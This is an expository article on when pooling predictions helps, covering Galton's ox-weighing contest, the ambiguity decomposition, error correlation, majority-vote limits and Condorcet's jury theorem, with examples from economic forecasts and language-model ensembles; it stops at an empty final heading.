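# When combining predictors helps: independence, correlated errors and diversity in crowds and ensembles

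## Pooling predictions and the terms needed to judge it

When several people or programs predict the same thing, combining their answers often gives a better prediction than most of them made alone. Statisticians, economists, political theorists and machine-learning researchers have studied this effect under names such as the wisdom of crowds, forecast combination and ensemble learning. Their most cited example is a competition to guess the weight of an ox.

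*Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reports on that competition, which took place at a livestock and poultry show in Plymouth. Competitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote on it what they thought the ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the closest won prizes. Some were butchers and farmers who judged cattle for a living, while others, Galton supposed, relied on hearsay and their own fancies. He borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, and ranked the remaining 787 estimates by size.

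The figures Galton printed contain errors that are still repeated. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give the ox's weight as 1,198 pounds and the median, the middle estimate in the ranked list, as 1,207. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's working papers and found a letter from the organiser putting the dressed weight at 1,197 pounds. The correct median was 1,208, which was 11 pounds too high, or a little under 1 percent. The mean, the sum of the estimates divided by their number, was 1,197, the same as the ox's weight. Galton's handwritten draft had the right median and the right error of 11 pounds but gave the weight as 1,198. The printed version made the subtraction consistent by changing the median instead of the weight.

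Individually, the competitors did much worse, and only one wrote 1,197. A quarter of the cards read 1,162 pounds or less and another quarter read 1,236 or more, so at least half the entrants missed by 35 pounds or more.

The ox is a single example, and it is famous because the crowd did well. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) concludes that the high accuracy people credit to crowds is an illusion produced by attention to the successes. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) adds that the usual explanation of crowd wisdom assumes unbiased, independent estimates, and that typical data do not support this assumption. Both criticisms are fair. It is more useful to ask when combining predictions helps, and by how much, than whether crowds are wise, and answering that question requires some terms.

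### Pools and the ways of combining answers

A *pool* is a set of predictors whose answers someone combines into one, and each predictor in it is a *member*. The 787 competitors are a pool, as are a jury, a panel of economists, and an ensemble, the machine-learning term for a group of computer models trained on different samples of the same data. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with popularising the idea among forecasters, who might once have searched for the single best method but now routinely combine several.

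Most people combine predictions using one of four rules. For quantities, the usual choices are the mean and the median. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters considers any other figure either too high or too low. When a correspondent named Hooker asked in *Nature* about the mean, Galton (1907) supplied it but still held that a ballot's verdict must be the median. His biographer Karl Pearson records in *Statistical Investigations* that Galton objected to the mean because it gives cranks a voting power "in proportion to their crankiness".

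The arithmetic supports him. If one competitor who guessed 1,197 pounds had instead written a million, the mean would have risen by about 1,270 pounds, to more than twice the weight of the ox, while the median would have moved by at most one place in the ranked list. There were no such cards, and the mean did better than the median because the low guesses were further from the centre than the high ones, which pulled the mean down from the median to the true weight. That result was not guaranteed, and Wang and colleagues report little consensus among forecasters about which of the two performs better.

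For classifications, where the answer is a label such as "guilty" or "spam", the common rule is the *majority vote*, or the most frequent answer if there are more than two options. By Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the majority vote of independent voters who are each more likely to be right than wrong becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. If members give probabilities, one can average those instead. The two procedures can disagree. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of rain at 90, 40 and 40 percent. The majority vote predicts a dry day, because two of the three think it more likely, but the average is 57 percent, so averaging predicts rain.

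The kind of answer limits how predictions can be pooled. Dietrich and List point out that a mean requires a proper numerical scale, so exam grades of A, B and C have a median but no mean. Unordered labels, such as candidates for an office, have neither, so voting is the only option.

### Error, bias and variance

The standard score for a pool's prediction of a quantity is *squared error*, the squared distance between the prediction and the truth. A guess of 1,207 pounds for an ox of 1,197 has a squared error of 100. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Two misses of 10 pounds have a total squared error of 200, while one perfect guess and one miss of 20 pounds have a total of 400. For classifications the score is *0/1 error*, which is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, no matter how close the wrong answer was. A doctor who misdiagnoses 8 patients in 100 has an average 0/1 error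 of 0.08. The doctor's *competence* is the probability of being right, here 92 percent.

Two predictors can have the same average squared error for different reasons. A thermometer that always reads 3 degrees high has a *bias* of 3 degrees. A thermometer that reads 3 degrees high half the time and 3 degrees low the other half has no bias, but its *variance*, the average squared distance of its readings from their mean, is 9. Both have an average squared error of 9. Averaging a hundred readings cancels most of the second thermometer's error, but the first thermometer's average is still 3 degrees too high.

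Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, use the textbook picture of a dartboard. Each dart is the prediction of a model trained on a different sample of data, and the bullseye is the right answer. The distance from the bullseye to the centre of the cluster is the bias; the spread of the darts around their own centre is the variance. For squared error the pieces add up exactly:

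average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is whatever unpredictability remains in the thing itself. A weather forecaster who runs 3 degrees warm on average, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4 degrees around that, has an average squared error of 9 + 16 = 25 before noise. For 0/1 error no such simple sum holds, which is one reason why the theory of pooling is tidier for quantities than for classifications.

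Bias matters to a pool mainly when the members share it. If every competitor at Plymouth had misread the card and guessed the ox's live weight, the average of the 787 guesses would have been a good estimate of the wrong weight, and more guesses would not have helped.

### Error correlation

Even without bias, averaging helps only to the extent that the members' errors differ. *Error correlation* measures how two members' errors vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if they tend to err in the same direction on the same occasions, 0 if there is no such tendency, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low.

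In a made-up example, four forecasters predict the noon temperature on four days. The table gives their errors in degrees. All four are equally accurate individually, so they differ only in how their errors correlate with forecaster A's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on Monday | +2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Error on Tuesday | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Error on Wednesday | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
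| Error on Thursday | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Average squared error alone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Error correlation with A | – | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average squared error when averaged with A | – | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Averaging A with B does not reduce the squared error, because B is in effect a copy of A. Averaging A with D halves it. Averaging A with C removes it, because C's error is always equal and opposite to A's. Forecasters would like to combine forecasts whose errors cancel this way, but Wang and colleagues note that they rarely can, because the forecasts in a pool usually come from similar methods applied to overlapping information.

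The usual formula for correlation first subtracts each member's average error, so a constant bias shared by every member doesn't affect the correlation. That bias remains in the pool's answer even when the error correlation is low.

When members classify cases, their error correlation depends on how often they fail on the same ones. Two spam filters might each misjudge 10 messages in the same set of 100. If they misjudge the same 10, the error correlation is 1. If they share one error, the average expected by chance (10 percent of 10), it is 0. If they share five, it is about 0.44.

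### Conditional independence

Two quantities are *independent* if knowing one gives no information about the other. Competent predictors are hardly ever independent in this sense, because they follow the same truth. A weaker property, conditional independence, matters for pooling. The University of Oxford's *Conditional Independence*, a chapter of lecture notes, defines two quantities as *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one gives no further information about the other.

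Someone who does not know the temperature of a room and sees one thermometer read 24 degrees will expect a second thermometer there to read about 24, because the readings are correlated. If they know the temperature is 22, the first reading shows only that the first thermometer is 2 degrees off at the moment, and their best guess for the second is still 22. D'Agostini (2015), in *Learning about probabilistic inference and forecasting by playing with multivariate normal distributions*, presents this model to physics students. In it, independent instruments measuring one quantity give readings that are independent given its true value and dependent otherwise.

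The dependence can be strong. If the room's temperature varies with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and each thermometer adds its own independent error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the correlation between the readings is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. The correlation between their errors is still 0. Positively correlated errors harm a pool, but agreement among members is weak evidence of them, since good thermometers also agree.

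That happens when something besides the truth affects them both. If the two thermometers hang over the same radiator, both will read high. Their readings are then not independent even when the room's temperature is known, since a high reading on one is a sign that the radiator is on. The radiator is a *common cause*, a factor that influences several members at once. Common causes also affect people who never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, concepts and methods, and even shared conditions such as noise or heat in the room where people decide. Jurors who hear the same lying witness are likely to be wrong together, even if they vote in secret and have not influenced one another.

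### Three benchmarks

A claim that a pool "does better" is incomplete without a baseline, and three are common. The *average member* is the mean of the members' individual performances. The *best member* is the member with the best record over all the cases. The *oracle* is an imaginary chooser who is right whenever at least one member is right.

At Plymouth the crowd's mean beat the average member by a wide margin, since the estimates had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds around the true weight. It could only tie the best member, because one competitor was exactly right, though nobody could have known which one before the butcher weighed the carcass. The best member and the oracle are the same for a single question, but they differ over many questions because different members are right on different ones.

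*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for all three, from pools of four different language models. On 100 questions from MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the average member scored 77.3 percent, a majority vote of the four 83.0, the best member 86.5 and the oracle 91.8. The vote therefore scored nearly six points above the average member but three and a half below the best one.

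Many disputes about pooling depend on this choice. Pappu and colleagues let their models discuss each question before voting, and report that such teams fall short of their best member by 6.3 to 41.1 percent. On these tests, however, "best member" means the best one for each question, which is the oracle. The largest shortfall comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the team scored 28.0 percent and the oracle 47.5. The best single model, which a user could have picked in advance, scored 29.0, one point above the team.

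Older work on people contains a similar disagreement. In a study by Simmons and colleagues, bettors made systematically biased predictions of sports results, which seemed to count against the wisdom of crowds. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed the data, defining a crowd as wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly drawn member. By that standard the crowd improved on individuals in every condition, although it was still not particularly accurate. When predictions are combined by a plain mean, an identity called the ambiguity decomposition guarantees that the squared error of the mean is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree.

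Anyone who builds a pool, or decides whether to trust one, needs to determine which benchmark it must beat, whether its members are independent, how much their errors overlap, and which measure of diversity captures that overlap. The remaining choices are whom to include, whether members can see each other's answers, and how to combine their answers.

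## Choosing what the pool must beat

The average member is the easiest benchmark to beat. The squared error of a plain mean is never larger than the members' average squared error, even if the members are biased, copy one another or share most of their errors. A few lines of algebra prove this and give the exact size of the gain.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their estimates are 90, 100 and 125. The mean is 105, which is 5 too high. Each person's error is the sum of the mean's error, which is the same for everyone, and the difference between that person's estimate and the mean.

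| Estimate | Error | Error of the mean | Distance from the mean | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −10 | +5 | −15 | 100 | 225 |
| 100 | 0 | +5 | −5 | 0 | 25 |
| 125 | +25 | +5 | +20 | 625 | 400 |
| Average | +5 | +5 | 0 | 241.67 | 216.67 |

If d stands for a person's distance from the mean, that person's squared error is (5 + d)², or 25 + 10d + d². Averaging this over the three people removes the middle term, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. That leaves 241.67 = 25 + 216.67. Rearranged, the general rule is

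squared error of the mean = average squared error − ambiguity

where *ambiguity* is the members' average squared distance from their own mean. In the example, 25 = 241.67 − 216.67. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity, the *ambiguity decomposition*, for groups of neural networks. Social scientists often call it the diversity prediction theorem, the name it has in the work of Scott Page.

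Ambiguity is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if all the members give the same estimate. This proves the guarantee without assuming that the members are independent or accurate. If the true value in the example had been 150, all three people would have guessed much too low, and the mean would have missed by 45. Its squared error would have been 2,025, against an average of 2,241.67 for the three people. The difference is still 216.67, because the members' distances from their own mean do not depend on the true value.

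One can therefore calculate ambiguity before knowing the right answer. The members' average squared error must also be at least as large as the ambiguity, since the squared error of the mean can't be negative. Krogh and Vedelsby used ambiguity to choose training examples. They trained five networks to reproduce a simple on-off wave, starting from a single example, and at each step added whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed on most. These networks learned the wave from fewer examples than networks that received random ones. However, members that share a bias can agree with each other and still be wrong, so low ambiguity doesn't prove low error.

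The identity also holds for a weighted mean, as long as the same weights apply throughout. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the proof line by line. If someone trusts the middle person most and weights the three estimates 20, 60 and 20 percent, the pool's estimate is 103 and its squared error is 9, which is 145 − 136. The benchmark is now 145, the squared error to expect from following one person picked at random, with a 60 percent chance of picking the middle one.

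None of this guarantees that the pool beats its best member. The mean beats the best member only if the ambiguity is larger than the gap between the average member's squared error and the best member's. Here the ambiguity is 216.67 and the gap is 241.67, so the middle person, who guessed exactly 100, beat the mean.

### Which errors and combiners keep the guarantee

Squared error is one *loss function*, a rule for scoring how bad a prediction is. The guarantee extends to every *convex* loss, meaning one for which the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. Absolute error, the distance from the truth, is convex. In the example, the mean's absolute error is 5 and the average member's is 11.67. But even when members disagree, the mean gains nothing under absolute error unless some estimates are too high and others too low. If the truth had been 150, all three people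 would have guessed too low, by 60, 50 and 25. Those misses average 45, the same as the mean's miss.

Mattei and Garreau (2023) proved in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that for convex losses the expected loss never rises as the pool grows, provided that nobody knows beforehand which members are better. In the example of the three estimates, the expected squared error is 241.67 for a randomly chosen person, 79.17 for a randomly chosen pair, whose mean could be 95, 107.5 or 112.5, and 25 for all three together.

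The mean's squared error never exceeds the average member's, but the median's can. If three people guess 100, 100 and 130 and the truth is 130, the median has a squared error of 900, while the average member's is 600 and the mean's is 400. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* states a different guarantee for the median, which is always at least as close to the truth as half the members. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed below the median is further away, and the same argument works in the other direction.

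Wood and colleagues found that, for a large family of losses, an exact ambiguity decomposition exists if the combiner matches the loss. The matching combiner gives the prediction with the smallest average loss when scored against the members' predictions. For squared error it is the mean. For *log loss*, a common score for probabilities, it is a rescaled geometric mean. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a 70 percent forecast has a loss of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

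Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an event at 70 and 97 percent. Their ordinary average is 83.5 percent. The geometric mean of their probabilities is √(0.70 × 0.97) ≈ 0.824 that the event happens and √(0.30 × 0.03) ≈ 0.095 that it doesn't. Rescaling these to add up to 1 puts the event at about 90 percent. The table compares the losses.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
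| Average loss of the two forecasters | 0.194 | 2.355 |
| Loss of the geometric mean | 0.109 | 2.271 |
| Loss of the ordinary average | 0.180 | 1.802 |

Both combiners beat the average member whether or not the event happens. The geometric mean gains 0.085 in both cases, so we can calculate its gain in advance, as with ambiguity. The ordinary average gains 0.013 if the event happens and 0.553 if it doesn't. Wood and colleagues do not claim that the matching combiner predicts better. Someone who expects an occasional confident forecast to be badly wrong would prefer the ordinary average here.

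### Majority votes

The 0/1 error of a classification is not convex, and majority voting has no such guarantee. If three voters judge the same ten items and each gets two wrong, the number the majority gets wrong depends on which errors coincide.

| | A's errors | B's errors | C's errors | Majority's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error shared | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | none |
| All errors identical | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
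| Every error shared by exactly two voters | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

In the first row, the other two voters outvote every mistake, so the majority is always right. In the last row, the majority gets 30 percent of the items wrong, although each voter gets only 20 percent wrong. Two wrong votes are enough to make the majority wrong, and here the six wrong votes fall two to an item, on three items. Identical voters make the majority wrong on only two items, because their wrong votes fall three to an item and the third changes nothing. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, called the best arrangement the pattern of success and the worst the pattern of failure. If the voters erred independently, the majority would be wrong about 10.4 percent of the time, well between these limits of 0 and 30 percent.

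An earlier paper by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, lists all 28 ways that three voters, each right on six of ten items, can distribute their errors. The majority's accuracy ranges from 40 to 90 percent, compared with 64.8 percent if the voters were independent. The majority beats that 64.8 percent in 12 arrangements, matches each voter's 60 percent in 11, and is worse than a single voter in 5. With 100 items, the majority is worse than a single voter in 31 percent of the 36,151 arrangements.

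These shares are not probabilities, and according to the paper, nobody knows which arrangements are most likely in practice. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, consider the favourable end very unlikely because real classifiers rarely have negatively correlated errors. The unfavourable end is also extreme, and a condition on how often most members err together rules it out. Without evidence about shared errors, though, a vote is not guaranteed to be at least as accurate as its average member.

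Mattei and Garreau saw both effects in a medical example. They trained a neural network to tell melanomas from harmless skin growths in photographs, then pooled many versions of it, each with a random part switched off. As they added versions, overall accuracy showed no steady trend. It rose on the images that a very large pool classifies correctly and fell on the images that it gets wrong. Log loss improved steadily on both kinds of image. Adding members moves a pool's prediction towards that of a very large pool, which improves a 0/1 score only where the very large pool is right.

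Pooling can help or hurt for the same amount of disagreement among voters. Suppose three voters split two to one on a yes-or-no question. If the two are right, the majority's error is 0 and the average voter's is one third, so the gain from pooling is one third. If the two are wrong, the majority's error is 1 and the average voter's is two thirds, so the gain is minus one third. Wood and colleagues proved that, for 0/1 error, no combiner makes the gain calculable from the members' answers alone.

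### Biased crowds and negatively correlated errors

The ambiguity decomposition compares the pool with a member drawn at random using the same weights as the mean. In practice people rarely choose whom to follow that way, since they tend to favour whoever seems skilled. Davis-Stober and colleagues allow for this by defining a wise crowd with two sets of weights, both fixed in advance. One set combines the members' predictions, and the other gives the probability of picking each member to follow.

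For the crowd's expected squared error to be no larger than the individual's,

(crowd's bias)² + crowd's variance − 2 × (crowd's covariance with the truth)

must be no larger than the same sum for the individual members, averaged with the chances of picking each one. *Covariance* measures how two quantities vary together, without rescaling to the range from −1 to 1, and its appearance here rewards predictions that rise and fall with the truth. If the quantity is a single fixed number, like the weight of an ox, the covariance is zero and only bias and variance count.

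Suppose two forecasters like the one described earlier predict a fixed temperature. Each is 3 degrees too warm on average, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, so each has an expected squared error of 9 + 16 = 25. Averaging their forecasts leaves the 9 from the shared bias unchanged but can reduce the 16 from the variance. If their errors are independent apart from the bias, the average has an expected squared error of 9 + 8 = 17. That rises to 21 if the error correlation is 0.5, falls to 13 if it is −0.5, and returns to 25 only if the errors are perfectly correlated.

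This small example reproduces two general findings of Davis-Stober and colleagues. The average of two biased forecasters is still better than either one, and negative correlation is better than independence. They conclude that the best person to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others, and compare this to an investor buying an asset that does well when the rest of the portfolio does badly. This describes an ideal case, since errors rarely oppose each other. They also note that using another measure of accuracy, such as average absolute error, can change their conclusions.

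### What happens against the best member

Economists' forecasts provide a harder test. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a panel of economists to predict figures such as economic output for the current quarter and the next four. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, treated each prediction as a separate contest like the one at Plymouth, with about 37 forecasters on average. Across 8,650 contests, the mean forecast beat every individual in only 1.7 percent, but it beat more than half of them in 66.8 percent. In one contest, 85 percent of the economists did better than the mean, because four of the 39 forecasts were so far off that they pulled the mean away from the rest. The ambiguity decomposition still held, since those four also raised the average squared error.

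Reia and Fontanari take the 1.7 percent as evidence that crowd wisdom is much ado about nothing. But beating the best forecaster in each contest is a severe test, because that forecaster is whoever happened to be closest that time, and nobody could have named them beforehand. This benchmark is the oracle, applied to quantities. To see what an ideal crowd would achieve, Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who were unbiased, independent and just as spread out. The mean of these crowds beat most members in 99.8 percent of contests, but beat all of them, including the luckiest, in only 16.3 percent.

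The gap between 66.8 and 99.8 percent is more informative because it suggests that the economists shared much of their error. Reia and Fontanari attribute this to bias. In 85 percent of contests, the mean was further from the truth than it plausibly would have been if the forecasters were unbiased and independent. Their test cannot distinguish a lasting bias from a one-off surprise, such as a recession that none of the economists predicted. Either would push the whole panel's forecasts to the same side of the truth, so averaging would cancel little of the error.

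In the follow-up study by Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, the mean forecast missed by about 20 percent on average over 15,455 contests. A randomly chosen economist missed by about 22 percent, the winner of each contest by 15, and a standard statistical model that extrapolates from past figures by 31. Pooling therefore recovered only about two of the seven percentage points that separate a random economist from the winner. Pooling takes no extra forecasting, but here it was far less accurate than the crowd in Galton's ox-weighing contest.

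Reia and Fontanari also tested the advice to seek more diversity, and found that crowd errors tended to be larger in contests with more widely scattered forecasts. For forecasts of economic output, the correlation between scatter and the crowd's error was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 two quarters ahead and 0.14 a year ahead. Wide scatter is often a sign that the question is hard. The identity allows the crowd's error to rise with ambiguity, because average error can rise by more than ambiguity does. If the person in the earlier example who said 125 had said 155 instead, the ambiguity would have risen from 216.67 to 816.67, and the squared error of the mean from 25 to 225.

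### When the best member can be known in advance

It is fairer to compare the pool with the member a sensible person would have chosen before seeing the result. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that combining is almost always better than picking a single best member, even in a biased crowd, unless one can identify that member with certainty. With the estimates of 90, 100 and 125, following the middle person gives a squared error of 0, following one of the other two at random gives 362.5 on average, and using the mean gives 25. Someone trying to pick the best person therefore has to succeed more than 93 percent of the time to do better than the mean.

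Even a picker that reliable would do better to turn the same information into weights. Suppose the picker would choose the middle person 94 percent of the time and each of the others 3 percent of the time. Picking gives an expected squared error of 21.75. A mean weighted by those percentages gives 100.45, a squared error of about 0.2. The ambiguity decomposition guarantees that the weighted mean does better for any set of probabilities, unless the picker is certain whom to choose. This is why Davis-Stober and colleagues can say that some rule fixed in advance always makes the crowd wise.

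For some tasks, a group can be certain which member is right. Davis-Stober and colleagues give the example of *intellective* tasks, such as proofs or crossword clues, where a person who has the right answer can show the others that it is right. The group should then adopt that answer, because averaging it with wrong ones would make it worse. Economic forecasts are at the other extreme, since nobody can show today that a forecast of next year's output is right. In between are cases where members have long records on similar questions. The member with the best record may then beat the pool, as the best single language model did on Humanity's Last Exam.

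The evidence favours pooling closely matched members. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested five language-model forecasters, four general-purpose and one trained specifically on forecasting questions. They used 113 yes-or-no questions about real events from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, scored so that always forecasting 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, because their probabilities were so similar. Bringing in the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. When the researchers allowed five forecasts per question, the best allocation was two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4, which was only third best on its own, lowered the score most, by about 1.7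 points.

In the paper, the best allocation never relied on a single model, partly because the search capped each model at three of the five forecasts. The trials with three models and freely varying weights are stronger evidence for mixing, because they allowed one model to take all the weight and a mixture still did better. In both cases the researchers chose the best mixture on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so it had some of the hindsight advantage that the winner of a forecasting contest has. A user who had to fix the weights before the tournament should expect a smaller gain.

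## Checking whether the predictors are independent

The guarantee for the mean holds even if the members copy one another, but majority votes have no such guarantee. Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known argument for majority voting, requires the voters to be independent. Before relying on the theorem, we need to know what independence means here and whether the voters are independent.

### Condorcet's theorem

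Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter independently has the same probability p of being right, where p is above one half. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. The table gives this probability, in percent, for three values of p.

| Voters | p = 51% | p = 60% | p = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
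| 1 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 78.4 |
| 11 | 52.7 | 75.3 | 92.2 |
| 101 | 58.0 | 97.9 | over 99.9 |
| 1,001 | 73.7 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

To see why the probability rises, add two voters to a group of 2m + 1. They can change the outcome only if the group is split by a single vote. If the wrong answer leads by one, two right votes overturn it, and if the right answer leads by one, two wrong votes do. Writing q for 1 − p and C for the number of ways to pick m voters out of 2m + 1, the first event has probability C × pᵐqᵐ⁺¹ × p² and the second C × pᵐ⁺¹qᵐ × q². The net gain is the difference between them:

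gain = C × (pq)ᵐ⁺¹ × (p − q)

The gain from adding two voters is positive whenever p is above one half. With p = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 1 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which raises the majority's accuracy from 60 to 64.8 percent. Going from three to five adds 3 × 0.0576 × 0.2, or about 0.035.

If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows, because the share of right votes settles close to p by the law of large numbers. With p = 0.6 and 101 voters, that share has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so the majority is wrong only if the share falls about two standard deviations below 60%. With 1,001 voters, it would have to fall more than six standard deviations. If p is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

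Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, use Condorcet's jury theorem to calculate that if each of 100,000 voters is right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Any modern democracy would then almost never be wrong on yes-or-no questions of fact. Because real democracies are not that reliable, they conclude that one of the theorem's premises must be false, and they identify independence as the false one.

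### Independent of what, and given what

Two voters are *causally* independent if neither influences the other. A secret ballot can ensure this, but it can't ensure the *probabilistic* independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, because common causes can still make their votes correlated.

Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. It keeps the advisers from talking to each other and adopts the majority's view. If the banks' published accounts overstate their health, most careful economists who read the accounts will be too optimistic. If all the advisers have learned the same mistaken theory about how loans go bad, they will misread accurate figures in the same way.

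Most statements of Condorcet's theorem require only that the votes be independent given the true answer, because competent voters' votes all depend on the truth and so are rarely independent without that condition. The advisers' votes don't meet even this weaker requirement. Suppose an observer knows that a recession is coming and then learns that 99 of the first 100 advisers have said it isn't. The observer will now expect the next adviser to be wrong too, because something has evidently misled the others. If the votes were independent given the true answer, the first 100 wouldn't change what the observer expects from the next. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, uses a case like this to argue that real votes almost always violate the premise, usually because they are positively correlated.

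The remedy is to hold common causes fixed as well as the correct answer. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of sunny weather that makes every juror think better of the defendant. If we know only that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote of "innocent" is evidence of sunshine, and so makes a second such vote more likely. If we also know the weather, one juror's vote gives no further information about another's. Private causes, such as one juror's bad night's sleep, can be left to vary because each affects only one vote.

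### Three jury theorems and a worked example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three jury theorems that differ in what they hold fixed. All three assume equally competent voters, and in all three the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. "Facts" in the table can be any circumstances held fixed, such as the true answer or the evidence.

| Theorem | Voters' being right is independent | Competence | Limit for a very large group |
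|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet's | with nothing held fixed | above one half overall | 100% |
| Conditional | given the facts | above one half whatever the facts are | 100% |
| Competence-sensitive | given the facts | more often high than low | below 100%, unless competence is always above one half |

Here, "more often high than low" means that competence is 70 percent at least as often as it is 30 percent, 51 percent at least as often as 49 percent, and so on for every pair of values equally far from one half. The limit is the probability that competence is above one half (that the facts are favourable) plus half the probability that it is exactly one half.

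Suppose a panel's evidence is sound in 80 percent of cases and misleading in the other 20 percent. Each voter is right 70 percent of the time when the evidence is sound and 30 percent of the time when it is misleading. Within each kind of case, the voters are independent. Over all cases, each voter is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 percent of the time. The table compares this panel with one whose members are also right 62 percent of the time but are fully independent.

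| Voters | Majority right, fully independent voters | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| 11 | 79.6% | 75.3% |
| 101 | 99.3% | 80.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

A very large panel is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right in 80 percent of cases, and adding voters cannot change this. The error correlation that causes this ceiling is only about 0.11 between any two voters, and its effect is hard to notice in a small pool. With three voters, the two columns differ by less than a percentage point.

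### Why competence and independence conflict

Condorcet's theorem requires voters to be competent and independent for the same choice of what to hold fixed, and this panel doesn't meet that requirement. Over all cases together, the voters are right 62 percent of the time, but they are not independent. They are independent once the kind of evidence is held fixed, but then they are right only 30 percent of the time on misleading cases.

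Dietrich argues that this conflict is general. To make independence plausible, one has to hold nearly all the common causes fixed, and some combinations of them will be misleading. Nobody can tell from the evidence alone whether a given case is misleading. If the evidence strongly suggests guilt, an observer can predict that nearly every juror will vote to convict, so their competence is close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if not. The observer can't tell which without already knowing whether the defendant is guilty, which is what the jury was meant to decide.

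Over a whole class of cases, competence is easier to defend than independence. Most cases aren't misleading, and Dietrich adds that anyone who noticed they were usually wrong could improve by voting against their own judgment. Independence is harder to defend because the evidence varies from case to case, and the votes vary with it.

Dietrich uses the distinction to explain a long disagreement over whether jurors who discuss a case and then vote in secret are still independent. Both sides were right, because the writers who said yes were considering one trial with its particular discussion held fixed, while those who said no were considering trials in general.

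### What a larger jury can and cannot find out

Dietrich and List (2004) apply this to courts in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's premises could hold if each new juror inspected the crime scene from another angle and brought back a separate piece of evidence, but this would require an endless supply of independent evidence. The premises cannot hold when all the jurors hear the same evidence in court and the law forbids them to use anything else.

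Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer of a trial who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the truth. Each juror agrees with this observer more often than not. As the jury grows, the majority's verdict becomes almost certain to match the observer's, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. A larger jury makes fewer errors in interpreting the evidence, but it can't correct misleading evidence. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, for example, a larger jury is more likely to convict.

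This limits how sure a court can be even after a unanimous vote. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty and the jurors are like the panel above, with sound evidence in 80 percent of cases. If a judge mistakes the jurors for independent voters who are each right 62 percent of the time, five unanimous votes for "guilty" seem to make the probability of guilt 92 percent, and ten seem to make it 99 percent. The correct figures are 79 and 80 percent, and no number of further votes can raise the probability past 80. A court that requires 95 percent before convicting could reach it only if more than about 83 percent of defendants were guilty to begin with.

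New evidence can overcome this limit, as when several doctors run separate tests on one patient instead of interpreting the same scan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that even separate tests may not be enough, because something about the patient's body could spoil all of them. Condorcet's guarantee holds only if the pool's members use separate sources that don't share a defect.

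### An objection to the revised theorem

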